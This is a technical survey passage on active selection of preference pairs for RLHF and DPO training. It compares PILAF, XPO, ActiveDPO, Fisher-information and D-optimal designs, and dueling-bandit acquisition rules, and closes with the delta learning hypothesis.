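PILAF has the best reward and objective in both settings. Contrary to the paper's introduction, one baseline in each setting has a lower KL than PILAF. With continuous labelling, PILAF's reward is only 0.08 higher than ordinary sampling's, and most of the improvement in the objective comes from staying closer to the starting model.

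With large batches, PILAF reached the baselines' final reward with about 40% less training. The researchers count this as a saving in both labels and computation. But each PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate, so generating 60% as many pairs still takes about 90% of the original computation. PILAF is therefore useful mainly when labels are expensive. In the first round, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every implied reward is zero and PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling.

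### How the sampler affects DPO's convergence

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies how many updates DPO needs and arrives at a closely related sampler. It defines the error on a pair as the true reward gap minus the gap implied by the policy. When the sampler picks both responses uniformly from all possible responses, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. When it mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which one response is tilted toward high implied reward and the other toward low, the error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the first bound is 0.07 and the second is about 0.0000002.

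The samplers themselves differ in speed, not just in their upper bounds. The paper constructs a case with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than a steady exponential rate. The mixed sampler is faster because it makes the same correction as PILAF, drawing each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'$. This cancels the part of the new error that is proportional to the previous error, leaving only a part proportional to the square of the previous error.

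The theorems are about update steps, not labels. They assume that each response has its own parameter and that gradients are exact, as if annotators had compared every pair infinitely often. The sampler reaches every response in this setting, so coverage can't fail. When the gradients contain a small amount of random noise, a version of the mixed sampler that discards some extreme pairs still brings the typical error down to at most 14 times the noise level. Shi and colleagues have no such guarantee for uniform sampling, but they haven't proved that it fails.

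For language models, they replace the uniform distribution with the policy and tilt more strongly than PILAF does. Their two tilted distributions are proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1.5}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-0.5}$ and $\pi_\theta^{0.5}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{0.5}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, PILAF's exponents are 1.1 and −0.1 for the first distribution and 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, the mixed sampler's policy beat the starting model 80.7% of the time on test prompts, compared with 78.3% for on-policy sampling and 73.3% for sampling from the starting model. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. The reward model that labelled the pairs also determined which response won. Most of the headline gain of 7.4 points over sampling from the starting model comes from sampling on-policy. The tilt added 2.4 points in the first test and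 0.9 in the second, where the standard deviation across three runs was as large as 1.7.

### What on-policy sampling misses

In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, an unusual behaviour starts at one in 10,000 responses and becomes the most common one because the reward model overrates it by one point. A batch of 1,000 pairs from the current policy has only an 18% chance of containing an instance of that behaviour. If the developer labels that batch and then trains all the way, they will probably get no warning from the labels.

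Labelling between smaller updates gives annotators a much better chance of seeing the behaviour. The same training could be split into five equal steps, each multiplying the odds of the behaviour by about 7.4, with 1,000 pairs labelled before each step. If nothing corrected the reward model, the expected number of examples in successive batches would be 0.2, 1.5, 11, 78 and 459. Annotators would probably see the behaviour by the third batch, when it makes up about half a percent of responses. On-policy data can therefore reveal an overrated behaviour before it becomes common, provided that labelling continues and the updates are small enough.

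This doesn't work for a good behaviour that the reward model underrates. Training makes the behaviour even rarer, so annotators never see it and the mistake stays. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. In their example, there are two possible responses, and the starting model almost never gives the better one. If online DPO runs for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one comparison per round, there is a substantial chance that every policy it produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value. That is only 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, but about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. When the penalty $\beta$ is small, the best policy can be very far from the starting model, and on-policy sampling may take a very long time to find it.

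Even efficient training methods can have this limit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines a class of algorithms for which the number of samples and training steps needed depends on how well the starting model covers good responses. These algorithms amplify good responses that the starting model already gives. If it hardly ever gives them, the guaranteed upper bound on samples and steps can be very high.

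PILAF doesn't remove the problem. If a response's implied reward is one point higher than that of other responses, its odds under $\pi^+$ are multiplied by only 2.7, so a response that occurs once in 10,000 samples remains rare.

### XPO: a bonus for less-tested responses

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) changes the loss so that the policy tries responses the labels say little about. Each round, it draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the starting model, gets a label, and then chooses the policy that minimizes

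$$\alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)$$

over all the comparisons collected so far. The second term is the ordinary DPO loss. The first falls when the policy gives less probability to responses sampled from the starting model, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the labels compare only the first two. The ordinary loss then doesn't determine the third response's probability, as in Song and colleagues' argument against DPO. XPO's bonus lowers the probabilities of the first two, so the third becomes more likely, the policy samples it, and an annotator judges it. If the response is bad, the DPO term then lowers its probability again. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term optimism for this principle of treating the unknown as good until there is evidence against it.

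The second response has to come from somewhere other than the current policy. Xie and colleagues note that if both responses come from the policy, exploration can fail even when the starting model has good coverage.

Their main theorem says that after $T$ comparisons the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

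apart from smaller logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the implied rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest coverage ratio under the best data distribution anyone could choose, which need not be the starting model's. In the example with two responses it is at most 2, because a dataset split evenly between them covers both, however rarely the starting model gives the better one.

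The guarantee requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a set of candidate policies that includes the best one, and an exact solution to a generally hard minimization problem. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ may also be enormous for real text, and the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 when rewards range up to 5.

The experimental evidence for XPO is thin. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and three rounds of labelling, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. The same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can change such results by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain. In the PILAF experiments, the hybrid baseline, which used XPO's pairing and modified loss, had the lowest reward in both settings.

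There is also a theoretical case for omitting the bonus. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues pair a response from the current policy with one from the starting model, without adding a bonus. They observe that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps the best policy's probability for any response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the starting model's. The starting model therefore has some chance of producing any response the best policy gives, and the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. In simulations, this method did about as well as more elaborate ones.

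That result doesn't contradict the one about online DPO, because its bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $10^{43}$, so the bound guarantees nothing for a dataset that people could label.

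## Estimating what a label would teach the reward model

Labels for most pairs of candidate responses would barely change the reward model. Before anyone labels a pair, an acquisition rule therefore has to estimate how much the label would teach the model.

### Ignorance and noise

Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the same comparisons, and their predictions average 50% on each of two candidate pairs. One pair is two equally good haikus, and all ten models predict a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first haiku. The other is a long and a short answer about a tax treaty, a subject the dataset barely covers. Five models predict a 10% chance that an annotator will prefer the long answer, and five predict 90%.

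Annotators will keep disagreeing about the haikus however many labels the developer buys, so the uncertainty about them is noise. The uncertainty about the treaty answers is epistemic, because labels would show which five models are closer to the truth.

| | Haiku pair | Treaty pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Variance between models | 0 | 0.16 |
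| Expected information gain (nats) | 0 | 0.368 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. For a predicted preference $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which peaks at $p = 0.5$. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and a label with two possible values carries at most 0.693 nats. A rule that picks the pair with the highest entropy can't tell the haikus from the treaty answers, because it uses only the average prediction.

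The variance between models does separate them. Each prediction for the treaty pair lies 0.4 from the average, and $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Expected information gain separates them too, by subtracting the noise that each model expects from the total:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ predictions $p_k$. For the treaty pair, the estimate is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If the annotator prefers the long answer, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the five models that predicted 90% from 50% to 90%, because they gave that label nine times the probability that the others did. The weighted prediction then moves from 0.5 to 0.82. A label on the haiku pair would not change the weights.

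Variance and information gain usually favour the same pairs, but information gain gives more weight to disagreement when the predictions are close to 0% or 100%. If two models predict 40% and 60%, the variance is 0.01 and the information gain is 0.020 nats. If they predict 1% and 21%, the variance is the same but the information gain is about three times as large.

The separation relies on an assumption about where noise comes from. Yang, Stante and colleagues point out in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, that the usual Bradley-Terry setup treats each response's reward as a fixed number and attributes all the randomness to the annotator's choice. Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for every response. That variance describes noise, so a developer who uses it to select pairs will tend to collect pairs whose labels are close to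 random.

### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

The ten models in the example form an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights and train separately. The models make similar predictions where labels are plentiful, because they all have to fit those labels, but their predictions can differ on unfamiliar responses, where they have no labels to fit. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random seeds alone produced diverse reward functions, although those functions scored an agent's trajectories, not text. Some developers also train each model on a different random resample of the comparisons.

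Ten copies of a large model take about ten times the memory and training of one. An epistemic neural network gets varied predictions with less of both by adding a random input, called the epistemic index, to a single reward model. Each value of the index gives a different reward function, and the spread of rewards across values measures the epistemic uncertainty. In a common design, the index picks one of many small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers, its embedding, and each head converts that embedding into its own score. Because the heads are small and share the language model, a hundred of them take little more memory and training than one.

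Heads that share an embedding and train on the same labels could easily learn the same function. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) counters this by penalizing each head for moving away from its random initial weights. Training makes the heads' predictions more similar where there are labels, and elsewhere each head keeps more of its random starting function. The measured uncertainty therefore depends partly on how the developer initializes the heads and on the strength of the penalty.

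Measuring uncertainty by the spread of raw scores across heads can also mislead a developer, because comparisons fix only differences in reward. If one head scores two responses 3 and 2 and another scores them 13 and 12, both predict the same preference, even though their scores for each response are 10 points apart. Yang and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero, and note that practitioners often overlook this step.

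The acquisition rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax avoids the problem by comparing predicted preferences within each head:

1. Generate $N$ responses to the prompt, 100 in their experiments.
2. Draw $M$ values of the epistemic index, which gives $M$ reward functions.
3. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, compute the predicted preference under each reward function.
4. Send the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference to an annotator.

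The same variance in reward can produce very different variances in preference. If two heads put the reward gap at −2 and 2, they predict preferences of 12% and 88%, with a variance of 0.145. If they put it at 4 and 8, they are just as far apart in reward but predict 98.2% and 99.97%, with a variance below 0.0001. In the second case, both heads agree on which response is better, and one label could hardly tell them apart.

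Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can waste labels on refining the score of a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. In their experiments, infomax did worse than a rule that compares responses with some chance of being the best.

### Fisher information

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training many models, but if the reward is a weighted sum of features, a formula gives the uncertainty directly. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the features of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $w$ the weights, and $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ the difference in features between two responses. The model predicts that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ with probability $p = \sigma(w^\top z)$.

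Write $c = 1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and $c = 0$ otherwise. The first two derivatives of the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair with respect to $w$ are

$$\nabla L = (p-c)\,z, \qquad \nabla^2 L = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The second derivative measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their best values, and so how firmly the label pins them down. It doesn't contain $c$, so a developer can compute it before anyone labels the pair. Adding it up over the dataset gives the Fisher information matrix

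$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

With many labels, the errors in the estimated weights follow a normal distribution with covariance $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$, and the variance of the estimated reward gap for a new pair is $s^2 = z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. If three pairs have $z$ of equal length and reward gaps of 0, 2 and 4, their factors are 0.25, 0.105 and 0.018. A developer would need about 14 labels on pairs with a gap of 4 to get as much information as one label on a pair with a gap of 0. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare labeling a pair with a large gap to watching a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

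It doesn't follow that the closest pairs are the best to label. Two nearly identical responses have a gap near zero because $z$ itself is near zero, and $zz^\top$ shrinks with the square of its length. Suppose the responses differ in only one quality and each step of it is worth one point of reward. A pair that differs by $t$ steps has a gap of $t$ and gives $t^2p(1-p)$ units of information about what a step is worth:

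| Steps apart | Predicted preference | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

A label is most informative when the reward gap between the two responses is about 2.4, where annotators prefer the higher-reward response 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.1 gives less than 1% as much information. This is why Shen, Sun and Ton advise comparing varied responses with moderate reward differences. PILAF samples wide gaps even more often, because it is designed to improve the policy's objective rather than to estimate every reward model weight accurately.

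Fisher information also explains how the variance rule and information gain differ. When the uncertainty is small, the variance in predicted preference is about $[p(1-p)]^2s^2$, while the expected information gain is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)s^2$. If two pairs have equally uncertain reward gaps, centred on 0 and 4, the close pair scores 14 times as high as the other on information gain and 200 times as high on the variance rule.

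### Spreading a batch over different directions

Annotators usually label pairs in batches, and the most informative pairs may all provide the same information. Suppose the reward depends on detail and politeness, the uncertainty about each weight has a variance of 1, and the reward model predicts a preference probability of 0.5 for every pair. The responses differ by 2 units of detail in pairs A and B, and by 1.6 units of politeness in pair C. On its own, A or B would add $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$ unit of information and C would add 0.64, so a rule that scores each pair separately would pick A and B.

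D-optimal design, a classical statistical method for planning experiments, instead picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. The determinant is large when the region of plausible weights is small. Before labelling, the information is 1 for each weight. Labelling A and B raises it to 3 for detail and leaves it at 1 for politeness, so the determinant is 3. Labelling A and C raises it to 2 for detail and 1.64 for politeness, so the determinant is 3.28 and D-optimal design picks A and C. Other classical designs minimize the average variance of the weights (A-optimal) or the largest variance of any prediction (G-optimal).

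To find the best batch exactly, a developer would have to check an enormous number of combinations, so Shen, Sun and Ton use a shortcut. They imagine labelling the whole pool, measure how quickly the determinant would fall as each pair's weight is reduced, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This favours directions that are rare in the pool. But two near-duplicates get nearly the same score, and choosing one doesn't lower the other's score, so the batch loses some of the variety that an exact solution would have.

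Shen, Sun and Ton tested the method on prompts from HH-RLHF, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B and labels from public reward models. Their own reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings. They treated its last hidden layer as the features and retrained the whole network after every batch. In each round, an acquisition rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The researchers measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

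D-optimal design did better than the alternatives on both measures, and its results varied less across five random seeds. The alternatives included choosing the comparisons with predictions closest to 0.5, choosing those with the widest predicted gaps, and maximizing the same determinant without the factor $p(1-p)$. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped D-optimal design but had no clear effect on the other rules. The results are learning curves and don't include an estimate of how many labels the method saves.

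All the rules improved when the pool included comparisons between responses to different prompts. This may not hold for human annotators. A simulated annotator can subtract any two scores, but a person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax law. A reward model's scores for different prompts also may not be comparable.

### Comparing the uncertainty estimates

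Every rule so far depends on how well the reward model's uncertainty reflects its real errors. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of estimating it:

- An ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights throughout the language model, with one set for each member.
- Dropout on a DPO-trained model, which randomly switches off part of the network at each prediction and measures how the implied reward varies.
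- A Bayesian linear head, which puts one linear layer on a frozen model and computes its uncertainty from the feature differences, as in the Fisher formula. To save computation, the researchers left out the factor $p(1-p)$.

They trained these methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Each method gave every response an interval of plausible rewards, and a prediction counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. The main score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident mistakes.

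The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. With a general-purpose Qwen 3 model, the two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than the two that fine-tune it. The frozen-model methods improved greatly when they started from a version of Qwen 3 already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that most earlier work used a poor starting point. A developer who already has a trained reward model like this one may need fewer new labels, unless they want to teach it new kinds of preferences.

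All four methods were fairly well calibrated, with predicted probabilities differing from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The corresponding error for the bounds on those probabilities was below 0.01 for the two base models the paper examines closely, and the *RewardUQ* project page gives a limit of 0.04 for all configurations. These errors are low partly because the researchers discarded hyperparameter settings with poor calibration on validation data. The measure for bounds also penalizes only those that are too narrow, so a model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect score.

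The interval test is less suitable for acquisition rules because it treats the two responses' errors as unrelated. For example, two similar answers might have rewards of 3 and 2, each uncertain by 1 point. The bounds allow a gap from −1 to 3, but if the errors come from a feature that both answers share, they cancel in the subtraction and the gap is always 1. Yang and colleagues also did not use the estimates to select pairs or train a policy, so their comparison doesn't show which estimate would save the most labels.

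### Near-ties and a guarantee on the number of labels

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the weights even where that uncertainty no longer affects which response ranks first. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim only to order every pair in a pool correctly. They put a confidence interval around each pair's estimated reward gap. Once the interval excludes zero, the better response is known with high confidence and the pair needs no more labels.

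Their greedy rule picks the pair whose interval must shrink the most before it excludes zero. This amount equals half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated gap:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Interval | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule that selects the widest interval would pick A, although its order is already settled. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the prediction closest to 50%, would pick C, and the greedy rule picks B.

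Zhao and Jun show how much the greedy rule can reduce the number of labels needed when each pair tests a separate feature. Suppose there are $d$ such pairs, all with a true gap of 1 except one with a small gap $\epsilon$. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval divides its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, because it stops labelling the easy pairs early. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

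Their general guarantee covers a different, more elaborate algorithm. It repeatedly solves for the best way to divide labels among the pairs that are still undecided. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top \mathcal{I}_\lambda^{-1}z}{(w^{*\top}z)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair gets, $\mathcal{I}_\lambda$ is the average Fisher information per label under that division, and $w^*$ is the vector of true weights. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap and the denominator is the true gap squared, so the hardest pair is the one whose uncertainty is largest relative to its gap.

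No method that reliably gets every order right can do much better than this term. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound that matches $\rho^*$ up to a factor of $1/(8p_B(1-p_B))$, where $p_B$ is the preference probability for the largest true gap in the pool. When that gap is 2, 4 or 8, the factor is 1.2, 7 or 373, respectively.

The full guarantee has other terms, which are very large. Before its main phase, the algorithm labels a warm-up set whose size grows with the square of the number of features. For the 15 features in Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, the formula requires more than 3 million warm-up labels, but the practical version they ran used 75. After selecting its pairs, the theoretical algorithm also has to collect fresh labels for all of them, because the confidence intervals aren't valid for data chosen in response to earlier labels.

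A more basic objection to the goal is that ordering a close pair takes many labels and gains little reward. If a pair tests a feature that no other pair tests, and its true reward gap is 0.1, annotators prefer the better response 52.5% of the time. It takes about 1,600 labels to put that rate two standard errors away from a tie, and getting the order wrong would lose only 0.1 points of reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should distinguish all responses, not just find the best one. They leave open how much the extra accuracy improves the final policy.

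They tested the greedy rule on HH-RLHF, using embeddings from a frozen Gemma 2 model and a linear reward head. Over 50 runs, it was more accurate on held-out comparisons than five other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The researchers say that D-optimal design levelled off because it ignores the labels, although their formula for it uses the current predictions. They also had the reward heads choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two reward models used as judges scored the greedy rule above every alternative. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero.

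The synthetic test, which used the more elaborate algorithm, shows that uncertainty sampling can fail badly because it considers only how close a pair is to a tie. Of the 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that all tested the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these pairs and learned little about other combinations. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than the other methods.

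### ActiveDPO: the policy's own gradients as features

A developer who trains with DPO has no separate reward model to supply features. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients of the policy's implied reward instead. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters changes the implied reward gap by about $z^\top\Delta\theta$, where

$$z = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

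This $z$ plays the role that the difference in features did before. ActiveDPO picks the pair with the largest $z^\top V^{-1}z$, where $V$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. A pair scores highly if it would move the parameters in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The rule updates $V$ after every pick, even within a batch, so a near-duplicate of a chosen pair loses most of its score. The score has no factor of $p(1-p)$, so a predictable label doesn't lower it.

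The full gradient of a language model has billions of entries. Lin and colleagues compute it only for LoRA adapters, compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, and scale it to unit length. They found that using fewer numbers hurt performance and using more didn't help. The scaling is meant to stop response length from influencing the choice, but the researchers contradict themselves about the direction of the bias, first stating that longer texts have smaller gradients and later that they have larger ones.

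Each round of the experiment selected 50 pairs from 3,000 candidates, which came from 1,000 prompts with three responses each. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on a summarization task and a question-answering task. Policies trained on the pairs ActiveDPO selected generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs from two earlier selection methods, though in one setting the difference had nearly vanished by the last round. One of the earlier methods, which partly favours pairs with wide predicted gaps, did worse than random selection on Llama 2.

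These results probably overstate the benefit of the selection rule. The same reward model, trained on human choices, labelled the pairs and scored the final policies, and the scoring used only 100 test prompts. The comparison with the other earlier method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), is also uneven because ActiveDPO generated new responses from the latest policy in each round, while APO kept the original ones. Some of ActiveDPO's advantage over APO may therefore come from on-policy sampling.

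A separate experiment supports the idea that the best pairs depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different data and then trained each on three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. But tailoring the choice to the model takes a lot of computation. ActiveDPO computes 60 gradients for every requested label when each round has 3,000 responses.

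### Where the linear approximation fails

The theory behind ActiveDPO covers very wide, fully connected networks, whose gradients hardly change during training. The implied reward is then almost linear in the parameters, so a direction that earlier labels tested stays tested. Lin and colleagues argue that the result extends to transformers, the architecture of language models. But fine-tuning can change a real model's gradients, and then the directions in $V$ no longer mean the same thing. Shen, Sun and Ton face a similar problem because they retrain their features after every batch. They conjecture that their method works because language-model embeddings are already close to linear features of the reward.

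The number of features is also a problem, because the Fisher formula describes the error in the weights when there are far more labels than features. But after ten rounds of ActiveDPO, a developer has 500 labels, which can cover at most 500 of the 8,192 directions. Most of the remaining directions look equally unexplored, whether or not people care about them.

Features can also fail to capture the difference that matters. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other 50. If the embedding barely changes with the number, $z$ is almost zero and the formula predicts that a label would teach the reward model almost nothing. An ensemble of heads doesn't help, because every head receives the same two nearly identical embeddings and gives the answers nearly the same score. Separately fine-tuned models are more likely to disagree, since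 each can learn its own features.

The most worrying failure occurs when the reward model is confidently wrong. The factor $p(1-p)$ should use the true preference, but the developer has only the model's estimate. Suppose the model scores a flattering answer 4 points above a plain one, while people would put it 1 point below. The estimated factor is 0.018 and the true one is 0.197, so the rule undervalues the label by a factor of 11 and will probably choose other pairs. An ensemble reveals the mistake only if some of its members don't share it. A developer who sets aside part of the budget for random pairs will still find such mistakes, but only as often as they occur in the pool.

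## Pairing close responses, strong responses or unequal ones

An acquisition rule can be designed to make the reward model accurate, to find the best response to each prompt, or to give the policy a clear contrast to learn from. Melikidze and colleagues compared five rules with different aims on the same prompts and candidate responses. The two that paired a strong response with a weak one led to much better policies than the other three, which did worse than picking pairs at random.

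### Dueling bandits

The three unsuccessful rules come from research on dueling bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between trying unfamiliar machines and returning to the best one so far. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses two options each round and sees only which one wins. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) studies the contextual version, in which the learner also gets some information before each choice. For preference data, that information is the prompt, the options are the candidate responses, and the annotator decides the winner.

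Researchers usually judge such an algorithm by its regret. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define the regret of one round as

$$r^* - \frac{r_1+r_2}{2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two chosen options and $r^*$ is the reward of the best one available. This suits a search engine that shows a user two results, because the user has to put up with both. Regret is zero only if both options are as good as the best one, so an algorithm that drives its average regret toward zero ends up comparing strong options with each other. But nobody has to use the responses in a preference dataset, and a bad response costs no more to label than a good one.

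### Five rules applied to four responses

Suppose an ensemble of reward models scores four responses to one prompt, and the developer takes one standard deviation on either side of the average as the plausible range:

| Response | Estimated reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.1 |

The highest plausible chance that an annotator prefers B to C is the sigmoid of B's upper bound minus C's lower bound, $\sigma(2.1+0.5)$, or 93%. The lowest is the sigmoid of B's lower bound minus C's upper bound, $\sigma(1.5-1.5)$, or 50%.

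InfoMax picks the pair for which these two chances are furthest apart. The difference is 43 percentage points for B and C, the largest of any pair, but only 4 points for A and D, because even the most cautious estimate gives A at least a 95% chance of winning. Dwaracherla and colleagues' infomax has the same aim but compares predictions within each head, whereas this version combines separate bounds for the two responses.

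Saha and Gopalan's own rule, Maximum-Informative-Pair, also selects for uncertainty, but unlike InfoMax, it first discards options that can't plausibly be the best. C's upper bound is below A's lower bound, so such a filter would remove C and D and leave A and B.

*Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) introduces MaxMinLCB. LCB stands for lower confidence bound, which here is the lowest plausible chance that one response beats another. For each response, the rule finds the opponent against which that chance is smallest. A's worst case is 43%, against B. The worst cases for B, C and D are 33%, 6% and 2%, all against A. The rule picks the response with the highest worst-case chance, which is A, and pairs it with the opponent from that worst case, which is B.

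Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible reward for each response and picks the response with the highest draw, so an uncertain response is still picked occasionally. Double Thompson sampling picks two responses this way, repeating the second draw until it gets a different response from the first. Melikidze and colleagues draw each reward uniformly between its bounds. A is then highest 81% of the time and B 19%, while C and D never are. The pair is therefore A and B, unless the rule reaches its limit on redraws and picks the second response at random.

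The original method, from Wu and Liu's *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016), samples win probabilities instead of rewards. According to the pseudocode in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021), it counts how often each option has beaten each other option. Those counts help little when every prompt has a new set of responses. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) gives a total regret bound of order $K^2\log T$ for $K$ fixed options and $T$ rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

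Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the response with the highest reward in one draw and the response with the lowest reward in a second draw. D always has the lowest reward here, so DRTS picks A and D 81% of the time and B and D the other 19%.

DeltaUCB gets a similar result without random draws. It picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. That chance is 98.4% for A over D and 98.2% for B over D, so it picks A and D.

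| Rule | Pair | Estimated reward gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | B and C | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Double Thompson sampling | usually A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DRTS | usually A and D | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | 3.5 | 1.75 |

If the estimates are right, DeltaUCB's choice has 17.5 times the regret of MaxMinLCB's. A bandit researcher would call it a terrible rule.

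### The delta learning hypothesis

Melikidze and colleagues based DRTS and DeltaUCB on an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that preference training can improve a model even when the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as that response is better than the rejected one in some useful way. This difference in quality is the delta. Training the model to imitate the same preferred response would leave it unchanged or make it worse.

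A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the effect. Llama 3.2 3B originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. They then used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, and it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, it wrote 1.1, and when they paired responses with equal numbers of headings, it wrote 6.1.

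The effect also holds for ordinary quality. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. They used DPO to make it prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to responses from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without anyone labelling the pairs. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's developers had built their own preference data for the same model, using responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Training on that data gave an average of 63.0.

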